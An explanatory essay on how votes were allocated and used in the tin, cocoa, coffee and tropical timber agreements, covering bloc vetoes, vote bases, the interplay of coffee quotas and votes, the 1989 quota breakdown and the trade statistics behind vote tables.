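If the tin council could not agree on new floor and ceiling prices, the existing ones stayed in force, which could help either side. Suppose the floor is $100 a tonne and prices in general rise by 10 per cent a year. After two years without agreement, $100 buys only what about $83 bought at the start, so consumers have gained a lower floor in real terms by refusing to raise it. If demand instead collapses and tin would sell for $80 in a free market, the $100 floor helps the producers, and consumers cannot lower it without the producers' consent. Buffer stock operations also continued unless the council agreed to restrict them, which became important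 in 1985.

In the late 1970s consumers were the ones refusing changes to the price range, but it is doubtful that they gained much. Witzig found that the range lagged behind the market from 1976. The manager sold the last of his tin in early 1977 trying to hold the price below the ceiling. Up to the end of 1980 the market price never fell below the top third of the range, so he could not restock. Consumers had kept the official prices down, but the council had no tin left to enforce the ceiling.

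Under the cocoa agreement of 1980, some price changes happened by default. The manager was to intervene around a lower price of 110 US cents a pound and an upper price of 150. If the stock's net purchases exceeded 100,000 tonnes within twelve months, both prices fell by 4 cents unless a special vote decided otherwise. Importers with 334 votes could therefore guarantee the cut even if exporters objected. After net sales of the same size, both prices rose by 4 cents unless a special vote prevented it, and exporters with 334 votes could guarantee the rise. The drafters kept each side's veto but let prices change when the two sides deadlocked, so that they would not stay far out of line with the market.

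Under the coffee rules, the effect of a deadlock depended on what the council had failed to agree on. If it did not set new basic quotas by the end of September 1984, the quota system lapsed unless the council decided otherwise. If it failed to agree on the other terms for a new year and the price was low enough, quotas continued, and the organisation's executive director set the total. But if the council met during the first quarter and still could not agree on a price range and quotas, the director's quotas lapsed too. In the long run, deadlock favoured members that preferred free trade in coffee, whether they were importers or exporters with more to sell than their quotas allowed.

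A new treaty can also stall if it needs support from both sides. The 2022 coffee agreement takes effect only when countries with two-thirds of the votes on each side have ratified it. In 2026 the International Coffee Organization reported that the countries that had ratified held 28.3 per cent of the exporters' votes and 15.2 per cent of the importers' votes.

### Did equal blocs have equal power?

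Both sides had the same formal veto, but each had to agree on a position to use it well, and seven producers could do that more easily than 23 consumers. Two producers could form a simple majority on their side, while the consumers needed at least four countries.

A small group's weakness is that it depends heavily on its largest member. The six tin producers could not reach two-thirds of their side's votes without Malaysia. The producers also wanted different things. Bolivia's mines were in hard rock at high altitude, with declining ore and old machinery, and Witzig calls it the council's highest-cost producer. Bolivia wanted higher floor prices and regular revisions to keep up with its costs, and it hesitated for almost a year before joining the Fifth Agreement. In coffee, the buyers had the larger leading member, the United States, which bought more than half of all imports in 1962.

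The argument for giving each side a veto is that each needed something from the other. Importers would have had little reason to help enforce the coffee quotas if the council could raise prices against their wishes. Critics usually object that an equal split ignores how much each side depends on the commodity, and it does. A fall in the price of tin could throw Bolivian miners out of work, whereas most Americans would hardly notice a rise. But more votes for the producers would have changed little as long as the council counted the two sides separately. To give producers more power, the council would have had to drop the consumers' veto, and the consumers would probably have left.

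A stronger objection is that equal vetoes do not give equal results. The side that is content with the treaty's default can wait, while the other has to offer something in return for a change. Under the tin agreements, the existing price range stayed in place if no decision passed, so the advantage could shift from consumers to producers when the market turned, even if the votes stayed the same.

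### How often did the councils vote?

There seems to be no published tally of votes for any of the three councils. Witzig describes some of the tin council's decisions, including contested votes on prices and a private bargain that needed no vote, but these are a poor sample because quarrels are more likely to be written about than routine agreements.

The International Coffee Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that its council usually decides by consensus and can vote when that fails. The page gives no figures, and an organisation has some reason to present its members as agreeing, but the rules now also favour consensus. Under the 2007 coffee agreement, the council must first seek consensus and may otherwise decide by 70 per cent on each side, as the International Coffee Organization reminded members when they were choosing a new executive director. The current cocoa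 agreement also requires an attempt at consensus before a vote.

Separate counting probably encouraged this habit of seeking consensus. A proposal that can win two-thirds of the votes on both sides already has the support of countries with most of the members' trade, and small concessions may be enough to bring in the rest. Consensus also gives a country with five votes a chance to hold out for concessions, though not for long if the others are willing to call a vote.

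## Should votes follow production, exports, consumption or the resource itself?

Malaysia could veto a two-thirds decision of the tin council in 1979 because votes followed the amount of tin each country mined. Witzig reports that Indonesia had the world's largest tin reserves. If votes had followed reserves, Indonesia would have held more than Malaysia. The vote basis, the statistic used to calculate market shares, could therefore matter more than the number of basic votes or the averaging period.

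### Tin: what a country mined and what it used

In allocating votes, the Sixth Tin Agreement counted a producing country's domestic mine production and a consuming country's use of tin metal. Smelting earned no votes. When Bolivia sent ore concentrates abroad for smelting under contract, the tin still counted as Bolivian, and the smelting country got votes only for the metal its own industries used.

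Basing producers' votes on production and consumers' votes on consumption worked well for most members, because the producers exported nearly all their tin and the consumers mined little. Article 5 of the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)* covered the exceptions. If a producer used a "substantial proportion" of its own tin, the council could count its exports instead of its production. If a consumer mined a substantial proportion of the tin it used, the council could count its imports instead of its consumption. Either change required the country's consent, and the article did not define "substantial".

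Suppose a country mines 10,000 tonnes a year and uses 4,000 of them at home. The ordinary rule credits it with all 10,000 tonnes, while the exception credits it with only 6,000. The country might still accept the exception, because its contribution to the buffer stock is set by the same percentages and would fall by up to 40 per cent.

Export quotas gave the other members a reason to prefer the exception too. If the council wanted to cut exports by a tenth and based this country's quota on its production, the country could export 9,000 tonnes, 50% more than it had been exporting. A quota based on its exports would be 5,400 tonnes.

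Under the Fifth Tin Agreement, Australia's votes were based on its exports, because it used much of its own tin. The negotiators' table of percentages for the Sixth Agreement used production for Australia, giving it 5.95 per cent, but net exports for Brazil, giving it 1.23 per cent, which would have been worth about 17 votes. The council set its own percentages later, so it may have gone back to using exports for Australia. Among the consuming countries, the Soviet Union, which published no consumption figures, had votes based on its imports.

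### Trade as a measure of what a country stands to gain or lose

There is a good economic reason to distinguish countries that supply much of their own demand from those that import everything they use. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of tin a year and mines 80. If the price rises by $10 a tonne, its users pay $1,000 more and its miners earn $800 more, so the country as a whole loses $200. A country with no mines that buys 20 tonnes loses the same amount. Net imports therefore measure how much a country loses when the price rises, and net exports measure how much it gains.

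The current coffee and cocoa agreements count trade for every member, so coffee that a country grows and drinks itself earns it no votes.

A share of world trade is a poor measure of dependence. Guatemala relied on coffee for most of its export earnings, but its votes depended on how much coffee it shipped compared with other exporters. A rich country that shipped the same amount would have had the same votes, even if coffee were a tiny part of its economy. None of the coffee, cocoa, tin or timber formulas gave a country extra votes for having little else to sell.

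### Three producers compared

This example uses three invented timber producers. The first has a large forest but exports little, the second has a small forest but exports a lot, and the third uses most of its timber at home. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are no basic votes and all timber sells at the same price.

| | Forest country | Exporter | Home user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest (million hectares) | 70 | 10 | 20 |
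| Production (million cubic metres a year) | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Exports (million cubic metres a year) | 8 | 27 | 5 |
| Votes if production counts | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Votes if exports count | 200 | 675 | 125 |
| Votes if forest counts | 700 | 100 | 200 |

Each basis gives a different country an outright majority.

Exporting countries would argue that votes in a trade council should follow exports, because they are affected most when the council restricts exports or changes the world price.

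The home user would reply that exports understate its effect on the market. If a building slump cuts its domestic use from the normal 55 million cubic metres to 45 million, it can sell another 10 million abroad, raising total exports from 40 million to 50 million. Export-based votes would give it only an eighth of the say, even though it could flood the market. Production-based votes would give it too much say, because it could decide export prices alone while selling only a twelfth of its timber abroad. They also reward a country for producing more, which is awkward if the council is trying to reduce a surplus.

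The forest country can claim votes because, although it sells little now, it owns most of the timber that the three countries could ever sell and bears most of the responsibility for what happens to the forest. But it might then outvote the others on trade rules that hardly affect it.

### The tropical timber formula

The tropical timber agreements combined several of these claims. Under the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983), the producing members shared 1,000 votes in three parts:

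- The three producing regions, Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, received equal shares of 400 votes, and each region's share was split equally among its members.
- Another 300 votes followed each member's share of the producers' total tropical forest resources.
- The last 300 followed the value of each member's net exports of tropical timber, averaged over the latest three years with definitive figures.

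The 1994 agreement kept this division, as did the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2006), which is still in force. The 1994 text appears in *Preparation of a Successor Agreement to the International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* (2004), a working document from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

If each of the three invented producers were the only member from its region, it would start with about 133 votes. The forest country would get another 210 for its forest and 60 for its exports, for a total of 403. The exporter would have 366 and the home user 231, so any two of the three could outvote the third.

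Each region gets the same number of regional votes, so countries in a region with fewer members get more each. The 1983 agreement's table of votes, used to decide when it could take effect, listed eight countries in Asia-Pacific and sixteen in Latin America. The regional allotment was therefore worth nearly 17 votes to each Asia-Pacific country and just over 8 to each Latin American one. Haiti, El Salvador and Trinidad and Tobago had 8 votes each, nearly all from the regional allotment.

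Under a further rule, African members pool the votes they earn from all three parts of the formula and divide them equally. The twelve African countries in the 1983 table had 243 votes, or 20 each with three left over. The three extra votes went to Gabon, Ivory Coast and Zaire, which would have had the most votes without pooling.

The rule still applies. In the distribution for 2026–27 approved by the International Tropical Timber Council (2026), eleven African members have 21 votes each and three have 20. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has Africa's largest rainforest, has 21, and so does Mali, much of which is desert. Forests and exports affect how many votes Africa gets but have almost no effect on how its members share them. If one of the fourteen exported enough to earn the region another 14 votes, it would get one of them. The treaties do not explain the rule, but it may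 have helped keep the African members together as a group.

Each consuming member receives 10 basic votes, and the remaining votes are allocated by volume of net imports. Producers' exports count by value, which favours countries that process their timber. Suppose two countries each export a million cubic metres, one as logs at $100 a cubic metre and the other as plywood at $300. The plywood exporter gets three-quarters of the votes the two countries receive for exports. This fits the agreements' aim of encouraging more processing in producing countries.

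The 2006 agreement lengthened the averaging period for imports from three years to five. It also limited growth in a consumer's votes to 5 per cent from one two-year budget period to the next. China's votes rose by the full 5 per cent, from 320 in 2025 to 336 for 2026–27, so it would probably have received more for its imports without the limit.

### Why did the forest count?

The treaties do not explain the resource votes, but their stated aims suggest a reason. The preamble of the 1983 agreement mentions the conservation and development of tropical timber forests, and one of the agreement's objectives is to encourage national policies for using them sustainably. The agreement has no buffer stock or export quotas. A council that wants to influence forest policy needs the governments that control the forests, including those that export little timber.

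The definition of a producing member also let a country qualify if it had tropical forest resources "and/or" was a net exporter, so a country with a forest but no exports could join as a producer. The *Agreement establishing the International Tropical Timber Bureau*, which set up a producers-only body, defined a producing country as one that both had a forest and produced timber.

Resource votes would do little to discourage logging, even though a country that clears its forest loses some of them. Suppose the invented forest country clears 1 per cent of its forest in a year and uses the timber to double its exports. Its forest votes fall from 210 to about 209, while its export votes rise from 60 to 100 once the three-year average reflects the increase, so the formula still rewards it for logging more. Because only shares count, no country would lose forest votes if all three cleared their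 forests at the same rate.

A better case for resource votes is that they give forest countries a voice that does not depend on selling timber. A government that stops logging loses its export votes but keeps its forest votes. That makes sense for a council concerned with forest management, but would make much less sense for one that sets export quotas, because countries with little to export could vote to restrict everyone else's exports.

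### What counts as a forest?

For voting purposes, the 1983 agreement defined tropical forest resources as "productive closed broadleaved forests", using the definitions of the Food and Agriculture Organization, the United Nations agency for farming and forestry. Closed forest is roughly forest where tree crowns cover most of the ground. "Broadleaved" excludes pines and other conifers, and "productive" excludes forest where law or terrain rules out commercial logging. The *International Tropical Timber Agreement (ITTA 1994)* (1994) used the same definition.

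Neither text specifies whether to compare forests by area or by volume of standing timber. Area seems the natural reading, but it gives a hectare of dense forest with valuable timber the same weight as a hectare of poorer forest.

By 2004 the definition was in dispute. In the draft that UNCTAD circulated for the new negotiations, the words "closed broadleaved" were in square brackets, marking them for further discussion. The 2006 agreement settled on natural closed forests and forest plantations between the tropics. It dropped "productive", "broadleaved" and the reference to the Food and Agriculture Organization.

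Changes like these can shift votes between countries even if no trees are planted or felled. A country with 30 million hectares of natural closed broadleaved forest, 10 million of them in parks where logging is banned, would probably have counted 20 million under the old definition and would count all 30 million under the new one. Because the new definition also includes plantations, a government can now increase its forest resources by planting trees.

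Exports are easier to check than forests or tin reserves, because a shipment should appear in the records of both the exporting and the importing country. The 1983 agreement called for producers to report exports by destination and consumers to report imports by origin, so the two sets of figures could be compared. There is no matching record from a trading partner for forest area. Satellites can now measure tree cover, but someone must still decide whether an area is natural forest, a plantation or too thinly wooded to count. Tin reserves would have raised a similar problem, because estimates change with exploration and with the tin price, which affects which deposits are worth mining.

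### A stock that changes slowly

Forest area normally changes much more slowly than exports, so forest votes should be steadier. The published votes are consistent with this.

| Producer | 1983 table | 2025 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 130 | 134 | 133 |
| Indonesia | 139 | 95 | 100 |
| Malaysia | 126 | 61 | 45 |
| Philippines | 43 | 15 | 15 |
| Vietnam | 18 | 24 | 37 |

Brazil has the world's largest tropical forest, and its vote total has hardly changed since 1983. Between 2025 and 2026–27, Malaysia lost about a quarter of its votes, while Vietnam's total rose by more than half. Exports probably account for most of these changes, because membership stayed the same and so the regional allotments did not change. This is an inference, since the council's table doesn't separate forest votes from export votes, and revised forest figures could also have contributed. The comparison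 with 1983 is even rougher, because the membership and the definition of forest have both changed.

Steady votes help a government predict its influence, but they also preserve the advantage of countries with large forests. A country that has managed a large forest badly for years can still outvote one with a smaller, well-managed forest.

Votes also cost money, since they set each member's share of the administrative budget. According to the International Tropical Timber Council's *Report of the Informal Advisory Group (IAG) at Its Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (2025), producers owed $3.28 million for 2025, or about $3,280 a vote. Togo's 20 votes cost it roughly $66,000. A country can pay for export votes out of its export income, but one that leaves its forest standing has to find the money for its forest votes elsewhere.

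By October 2025 only 11 of the 37 producers had paid, and a member that stays in arrears for long enough loses its right to vote. The organisation's executive director suggested that some producers had lost interest because there was less money for projects in their countries, so the way votes are allocated may not be the cause.

The 2006 agreement now runs until December 2029, and members have begun preparing its successor. A working group proposed to discuss membership categories, votes and contributions during 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that the committee preparing the negotiations was expected to meet for the first time in Yokohama in November 2026.

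## How did export quotas and votes affect each other in the coffee agreements?

The coffee council limited exports, which affected the trade figures used to set later votes. An exporter that won a larger quota could ship more coffee, which in time brought it more votes for the next quota negotiation. The tropical timber council never limited exports, so its members' trade figures showed what they had managed to sell.

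How strongly export quotas and votes affected each other depended on what votes were based on and who set the quotas. Both rules changed from one agreement to another.

### From votes based on quotas to votes based on exports

Each large exporter had a basic quota, a reference figure for dividing up the year's total. Coggins (1993), in *Rationalizing the International Coffee Agreement Virtually*, says that exporters' votes depended on the historical size of their quotas. This description fits the 1962 and 1968 coffee agreements, and the 1975 cocoa agreement used the same rule. Under this rule, a larger basic quota immediately gave a country more votes, even if it could not export enough to fill the quota.

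The Tractatenblad's *Internationale Koffieovereenkomst, 1976* (1976), the Dutch printing of the 1976 coffee agreement, bases exporters' votes on their past exports to importing members. At first the council averaged exports over the coffee years 1968/69 to 1971/72 (a coffee year starts in October). From 1978 it added newer years one at a time but skipped 1972/73 to 1975/76, the period after the earlier quota system broke down. Three of the four years in the 1978 average came from the old quota period, so the votes still largely reflected the old quotas. The tin council, by contrast, left out periods of export control.

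The 1976 agreement also calculated basic quotas from past exports. If quotas returned in 1978/79 or later, an exporter's basic quota was its average exports in the old base period or its average for 1976/77 and 1977/78, whichever was higher. Suppose two exporters each averaged 10 million bags in the base period, but in the two later years one averaged 14 million and the other 8 million. Their basic quotas are 14 million and 10 million. The growing exporter's share of the pair's quota rises from 50 to 58 per cent without its having to win a vote, although it now ships 64 per cent of their coffee.

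The 1983 agreement kept votes based on exports but returned the basic quotas to negotiation. According to the Irish Treaty Series text, the council had to set them for at least two years from October 1984. (Coggins says that the yearly quota decisions needed only a simple majority, but the 1976 and 1983 texts both require two-thirds of the votes on each side.)

| Coffee agreement | Exporters' proportional votes followed | Basic quotas came from |
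|---|---|---|
| 1962 and 1968 | Basic quotas | Negotiation |
| 1976 | Exports to importing members, averaged over four selected coffee years | A formula using past exports to importing members |
| 1983 | Exports to importing members, averaged over the previous four calendar years | A council decision, by two-thirds on each side |

More than twenty small exporters had no basic quota under the 1983 agreement. The treaty fixed how many votes each held beyond its basic votes, so exporting more coffee did not gain them votes unless they asked for a basic quota.

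### Two rounds of negotiation

Suppose an exporter has 20 per cent of the total quota and 200 of the exporters' 1,000 votes. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there are no basic votes and every exporter fills its quota exactly. The council negotiates quotas once a year, and an exporter gets another percentage point of the total quota for every 20 votes it has gained since the last negotiation. In the first negotiation, the exporter cites its new plantations and gets two extra percentage points.

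| | Votes follow quotas | Votes follow four-year average exports | Four-year average, with only 70% of the quota open to negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota share after the first negotiation | 22% | 22% | 21.4% |
| Votes at the second negotiation | 220 | 205 | 204 |
| Quota share after the second negotiation | 23% | 22.25% | 21.5% |
| Votes at the third negotiation | 230 | 211 | 207 |

Averaging delays the gain without reducing it. If the negotiations continue in the same way, the country's share approaches 24 per cent in both of the first two columns. Each extra point of quota eventually brings ten votes, which win another half point, so the original gain of 2 points grows to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., or 4 points in total.

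The third column follows the 1976 and 1983 agreements, which divided at least 70 per cent of the total quota according to basic quotas and the rest according to each exporter's stocks of unsold coffee. The figures are for a country that keeps a fifth of the stocks. Because part of the quota is not open to negotiation, the country's share rises less and more slowly, approaching only about 22.2 per cent.

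In practice, votes do not turn into quotas this smoothly. Because 334 votes are enough to block a decision, four more could matter a great deal to a country with 330, while even twenty more may change nothing for a country whose allies can already block. The importers also had to approve the quotas.

### Exports that earned no votes

Under the 1976 and 1983 agreements, only exports to importing members counted towards votes, and the quotas limited those same exports. Exporters could sell as much as they liked to countries outside the agreement, but those sales earned no votes. While quotas were in force, an exporter could therefore outgrow its quota with almost no effect on its votes. For example, if two countries each filled a quota of 2 million bags and one sold another 3 million to non-members, it would export two and a half times as much as the other but have the same number of votes.

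An exporting country could still gain votes if other exporters fell short of their quotas. The 1983 agreement required members to declare any quota they expected to leave unused, so that exporters with spare coffee could use it. Those extra shipments went to importing members and so raised the votes of the countries that made them.

A country could not benefit for long from exporting more than its quota, because the council deducted 110 per cent of the excess from its later quotas. After a third offence, the council also suspended the country's votes until it had decided whether to expel the country.

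The part of the quota based on stocks gave some relief to countries with a growing surplus. A country with 5 per cent of the basic quotas and 10 per cent of the stocks received 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10, or 6.5 per cent of the total. But coffee sold to non-members was no longer in stock, so the country had to choose between selling it cheaply now and keeping it to get a larger quota later.

### Did voting power bring larger quotas?

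In *On the Operations of the International Coffee Agreement*, Bates and Lien (1985) studied how the council allocated export quotas in 1982. They treated the allocation as a game in which countries with different numbers of votes form coalitions. They measured each country's power by its Shapley value, which is its chance of supplying the deciding votes, calculated the same way as for Malaysia in the tin council.

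If four exporters have 400, 300, 200 and 100 votes and a decision needs two-thirds, their Shapley values are 58, 25, 8 and 8 per cent. Nothing can pass without the largest exporter, which needs the support of either the second or both the third and fourth. The third therefore has no more power than the fourth, despite having twice as many votes.

Votes and export quotas affected each other, so Bates and Lien estimated the two relationships together as simultaneous equations. They assumed that the council revised votes a year late, and argued that this made little difference because market shares changed slowly. Two statistical methods gave them almost the same estimates.

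Bates and Lien acknowledge that the Shapley value treats every coalition as equally likely, which is often untrue. For example, Central American countries that sold similar coffee were presumably more likely to vote with one another than with Brazil. In their other paper on the coffee organisation, Bates and Lien asked whether the Shapley value was the right tool for this kind of bargaining.

A bigger difficulty is that large exporters would probably get large quotas even if nobody voted. A close match between voting power and quotas is therefore weak evidence that votes affected quotas, unless the voting model predicts quotas better than a simpler model based only on past exports. One reader of the 1985 study asked whether it should report alternative models. Bates and Lien declined, arguing that their equations followed the organisation's actual rules and that any others would describe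 a different institution.

An earlier working paper by Bates and Lien (1984), *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement*, used the voting rules to predict which allocations could pass, then checked those predictions against the proposals that passed and failed in 1982. This test gives better evidence about voting, because the size of past exports cannot easily explain why one proposal fails and a slightly different one passes.

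Coggins looked for a rule that would reproduce the 1984/85 quotas without modelling the voting. His rule picks the quotas that maximise the product of the members' gains, with some members weighted more than others. It matched the actual quotas and predicted the market after 1989 reasonably well. That suggests the quotas were a fairly orderly compromise, but the compromise could have come from votes, market strength or both.

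His description of the yearly meeting suggests that drafting the proposal was another source of power. A handful of the larger members drafted it before the whole council voted. Small exporters could vote against the draft but had little part in writing it. In 1982 Jamaica's annual quota fell from as much as 40,000 bags to 17,388, although the country had planned the development of its Blue Mountain coffee area around the old figure. Jamaica still signed the next agreement, but attached a complaint.

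### Voting on other countries' limits

Under the 1983 coffee agreement, exporters with an annual quota of 100,000 bags or less were exempt from quarterly limits and from changes to quotas during the year, but they could still vote to cut other exporters' quotas. Nine countries were probably in this position, with about 27 votes between them, so the exemption is unlikely to have affected many decisions.

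The 1975 cocoa agreement matched votes to obligations more closely. It exempted countries that exported only fine or flavour cocoa from export quotas and gave them no vote on those quotas. Like its 1980 successor, it also gave them no vote on the buffer stock. The drawback is that a rule may affect a country it does not bind. For example, if quotas made ordinary cocoa more expensive, some buyers might switch to fine or flavour cocoa. But a country has a weaker claim to vote on a restriction if it will not have to follow it.

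### Why did the quotas end in 1989?

Exporters were already disagreeing about how to divide the market before importers joined. Under the producers' agreement of 1959, as Bilder describes it, an exporter could choose a quota of either 90 per cent of its exports in its best year from 1949 to 1958 or 88 per cent of the coffee it currently had available to export. The second option was open only to countries with less than 2 million bags available, which excluded Brazil and Colombia. A small exporter whose best year was 1 million bags, but which now had 1.5 million available, could claim 900,000 bags under the first option and 1.32 million under the second. Like long averaging periods, quotas based on past exports favour established exporters.

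By the late 1980s the growing exporters had a strong case for larger quotas. Coffee drinkers increasingly wanted milder coffee, but the quotas still reflected older buying habits. Brazil's share of the world market had been falling since 1980, and the United States criticised Brazil for refusing a smaller quota.

The council could not easily fix this by raising the total. Quota adjustments during the year normally had to change all the main exporters' quotas by the same percentage. In 1983/84 the exporters of mild coffee had about 43.5 per cent of the quotas that the council divided among the main exporters. If buyers wanted 50 bags of mild coffee and 50 of other kinds, the council would have had to release 115 bags to supply enough mild coffee, including 65 of other kinds. The 1983 agreement did allow the council to adjust quotas by type of coffee, but that too needed two-thirds of the votes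 on each side.

Importers also objected to cheap sales outside the agreement. Exporters had promised not to offer non-members better terms, and Switzerland asked the council to enforce that promise when signing the 1983 agreement. The quotas made the promise hard to keep, because exporters could sell their surplus coffee only to non-members. By one estimate, the quotas raised the price in member countries by 30 per cent in 1982 and 1983 and lowered it elsewhere by 10 per cent. By that estimate, if prices would otherwise have been equal, non-members paid nearly a third less than members.

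The quota shares for 1983/84 give a rough idea of how the votes were divided. The treaty limited the 40 exporting members to 150 basic votes in total, so each had three. The estimates below assume that the main exporters' other votes followed their quota shares.

| Exporters | Share of the main exporters' quotas (%) | Votes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Ethiopia | 33.45 | 286 |
| Eleven exporters of "other mild" coffee, mostly Latin American | 23.36 | 228 |
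| Exporters of robusta, a cheaper and harsher kind | 23.07 | 214 |
| Colombia, Kenya and Tanzania | 20.12 | 177 |
| Twenty others, nearly all small | – | 95 |

Brazil had about 261 votes and could have blocked a change in quotas with the help of OAMCAF, a group of African countries that mainly exported robusta and had about 112 votes. Both stood to lose from a shift towards milder coffee. The eleven "other mild" exporters could have blocked a renewal of the old quotas if Kenya, Tanzania and most of the small exporters had joined them. So each camp could probably block the other's quotas, but neither could get its own adopted.

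The agreement was also due to expire at the end of September 1989. Extending or renegotiating it needed the support of 58 per cent of the members, holding at least 70 per cent of all the votes on each side. Because the rule counted all votes, not just those cast, staying away had the same effect as voting against. On 4 July 1989, with no new agreement in prospect, the council suspended the quotas.

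Coggins blames the breakdown mainly on smaller exporters' dissatisfaction with their quotas, and adds that some importers had tired of high prices. The voting rules probably made both problems worse, because they based votes on exports that the quotas had already limited and let either camp block a compromise. But a different voting rule would probably not have saved the quotas, because the council could not make Brazil restrict its exports. Any member could leave at 90 days' notice. Importing members were supposed to limit their purchases from a country that left, but they were unlikely to keep doing so to support prices they already thought too high. The changes in demand and the cheap sales to non-members were the deeper causes.

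Brazil encouraged the creation of the agreement in the 1960s. Jarvis notes in *The Rise and Decline of Rent-Seeking Activity in the Brazilian Coffee Sector* that the quotas also produced large rents in Brazil, meaning profits from the right to export rather than from growing coffee. By 1989, though, the head of Brazil's state coffee institute thought the country was efficient enough to manage without the organisation's help.

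The organisation's average indicator price was $1.34 a pound over the last five years of the quota system and 77 cents over the next five. If Brazil had accepted a quota a tenth smaller and the old price had held, it would have earned as much as it would have by exporting 57 per cent more than its old quota at the new price. Some of the fall in price may have had causes other than the end of the quotas, and nobody could have known in July 1989 how large it would be. The fall also hurt the exporters that had wanted larger quotas. Foli reports that in 1985 coffee brought in between 25 and 63 per cent of the export revenue of five Central American countries, all of them among the eleven "other mild" exporters.

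## Who supplied the figures behind the votes, and how were they disputed?

The export figures behind the coffee quotas and votes came mostly from the exporting governments, which all had an interest in what the figures showed. The coffee organisation has no customs officers, so it can only compare exporters' records of what they shipped with importers' records of what arrived. Much of the export data came from certificates of origin, which the 1962 agreement introduced to police quotas.

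### From the port to the vote table

Suppose an exporter in Honduras ships 300 bags of coffee, about one container, to Germany. The Honduran authorities issue a certificate of origin, customs officers record the export, and the shipping line issues a bill of lading, its receipt for the cargo. The International Coffee Organization's *Compliance with the provision of statistical data during the eight complete years* (2010) describes the reports that the 2001 agreement then required. Honduras had to send the secretariat in London its total exports within 30 days of the end of the month, and a breakdown by destination and form of coffee, with volumes and values, within 60 days. It also had to send the certificates, either as electronic files or on paper with the bills of lading. Germany had 60 days to report its imports by country of origin.

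Honduras based its monthly breakdown on the certificates, so the two could easily contain the same mistake. Only the German report came from a different government.

Under the International Coffee Organization's *Procedure for Addressing Significant Discrepancies in Exports/Imports data* (2022), the secretariat compares members' figures with other official data from the same country and with UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database. It then totals the figures for each calendar year and averages the latest four years. For the 2025/26 votes, it sent members the results on 23 July 2025 and gave them until 1 September to suggest changes, with an official source for each. The council met in mid-October to approve the votes. The International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026) used the same trade figures the following March, so an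 error not corrected over the summer could affect votes for the whole coffee year.

A single container hardly affects an exporter's votes. In the first 2025/26 distribution, an exporter needed average exports of about 133,000 bags a year for each proportional vote, so Honduras would have to ship some 1,800 extra containers over the four years to gain one more vote.

### Zeros and round numbers

The statistics behind the 2025/26 votes are in document ED-2488/25. The July version, the International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025), lists every member's trade for each year from 2021 to 2024. It has no symbols or footnotes to distinguish reported figures from estimates, although members have agreed that the secretariat may fill gaps from other official sources.

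The zeros for Gabon and Venezuela could mean that they exported no coffee or that nobody supplied figures. Madagascar's exports appear as 19 bags in 2022, 1,024 in 2023 and 142,985 in 2024, which looks more like patchy reporting than a real boom. Ethiopia's figure for 2024 is exactly 6,340,000 bags, 78 per cent more than the year before. Such a round number may be an estimate or a reported total that somebody rounded.

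Vietnam's figures are more puzzling. They rise from 11.7 million bags in 2021 to 16.9 million in 2022, then fall to 7.8 million. Vietnam usually ranks as the world's second-largest coffee exporter, well ahead of Colombia, but on the four-year average it comes third, behind Colombia, so some of its exports may be missing.

Gaps like these matter more when the exporter is large. If Madagascar had exported 142,985 bags every year, it would have gained one vote. If Vietnam's true average were twice the listed 11.1 million bags, it would have had about 156 votes instead of 89, and Brazil would have dropped from 325 to about 295.

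A revised version, ED-2488/25 Rev. 1, supplied the figures for the October vote table. The International Coffee Council used the same averages for all 42 exporters as in July, so if any exporter objected, its average did not change. Only two importers' averages changed. Japan's fell by 0.2 per cent and the EU's rose by more than a quarter.

Now that there are no quotas, an exporter whose figures are understated has little reason to complain, because more votes would also mean a larger contribution to the budget. In the example above, a correction would raise Vietnam's share of the budget from about 4.5 to 7.8 per cent. The other exporters would pay less, so they have more reason to check Vietnam's figures than Vietnam does. But the July document refers to objections by the "Members concerned", which seems to leave each country to correct its own figures.

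### Who failed to report?

The 2010 compliance report shows how uneven the returns were under the 2001 agreement.

| Exporting members' reporting | Countries | Share of exports, 2006–2009 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full and satisfactory | 24 | 89.6 |
| Poor | 6 | 2.8 |
| Failing to meet their obligations | 15 | 3.7 |

Countries outside the agreement accounted for the rest. Eight exporters, including Haiti, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, sent no usable monthly report in almost nine years. Côte d'Ivoire, a much larger exporter, sent no certificates after October 2001, but it sent monthly reports for most of the period, though they were often incomplete. Under the present formula, the exports of the fifteen countries that failed to report properly would be worth about thirty votes in total, so even a large error in one country's figures would usually shift only a few votes.

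Importers did much better at reporting. Hungary was the only one that failed to comply, and the 29 that reported satisfactorily bought 99.1 per cent of the importing members' coffee. The secretariat could therefore add up what the importing members said they had bought from a country like Haiti. That method misses sales to countries that do not report, and it counts coffee twice if one importer resells it to another and both record Haiti as the origin.

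### Getting round the certificates

Importing governments seem to have valued the certificates mainly as a way to enforce quotas. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87 of 26 January 1987* let coffee enter the European Community without a certificate while quotas were suspended, whether or not it came from a member of the agreement. The coffee organisation still had rules for certificates in such periods, but European customs officers no longer asked importers for them.

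Certificates survived the end of the quotas in 1989 because they produce useful data. The International Coffee Organization's *ICO’s Statistical Rules & Regulations* page still lists them among the rules, and Brazil proposed changes to them in 2022, according to the agenda papers on its *Statistics Committee (2021/22)* (2022) page.

While quotas were in force, a false certificate could be worth a lot of money. Non-members paid nearly a third less for coffee than members in 1982 and 1983, according to the estimate mentioned earlier. If the same gap applied to the average price of $1.34 a pound in the last years of the quotas, coffee sold for about 93 cents a pound outside the agreement. Anyone who bought a 60-kilogram bag at that price and used a false certificate to get it into a member country could make about $54 before costs, or $16,000 on a container.

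A trader could do this by falsifying the coffee's origin, for example with a forged certificate from a country that had quota to spare. Growers could smuggle their crop to a neighbouring country with unused quota, whose officials would certify it as local coffee, perhaps in good faith. Or an exporter could declare a shipment for a non-member country, where no quota applied, and a trader could then divert it to a member.

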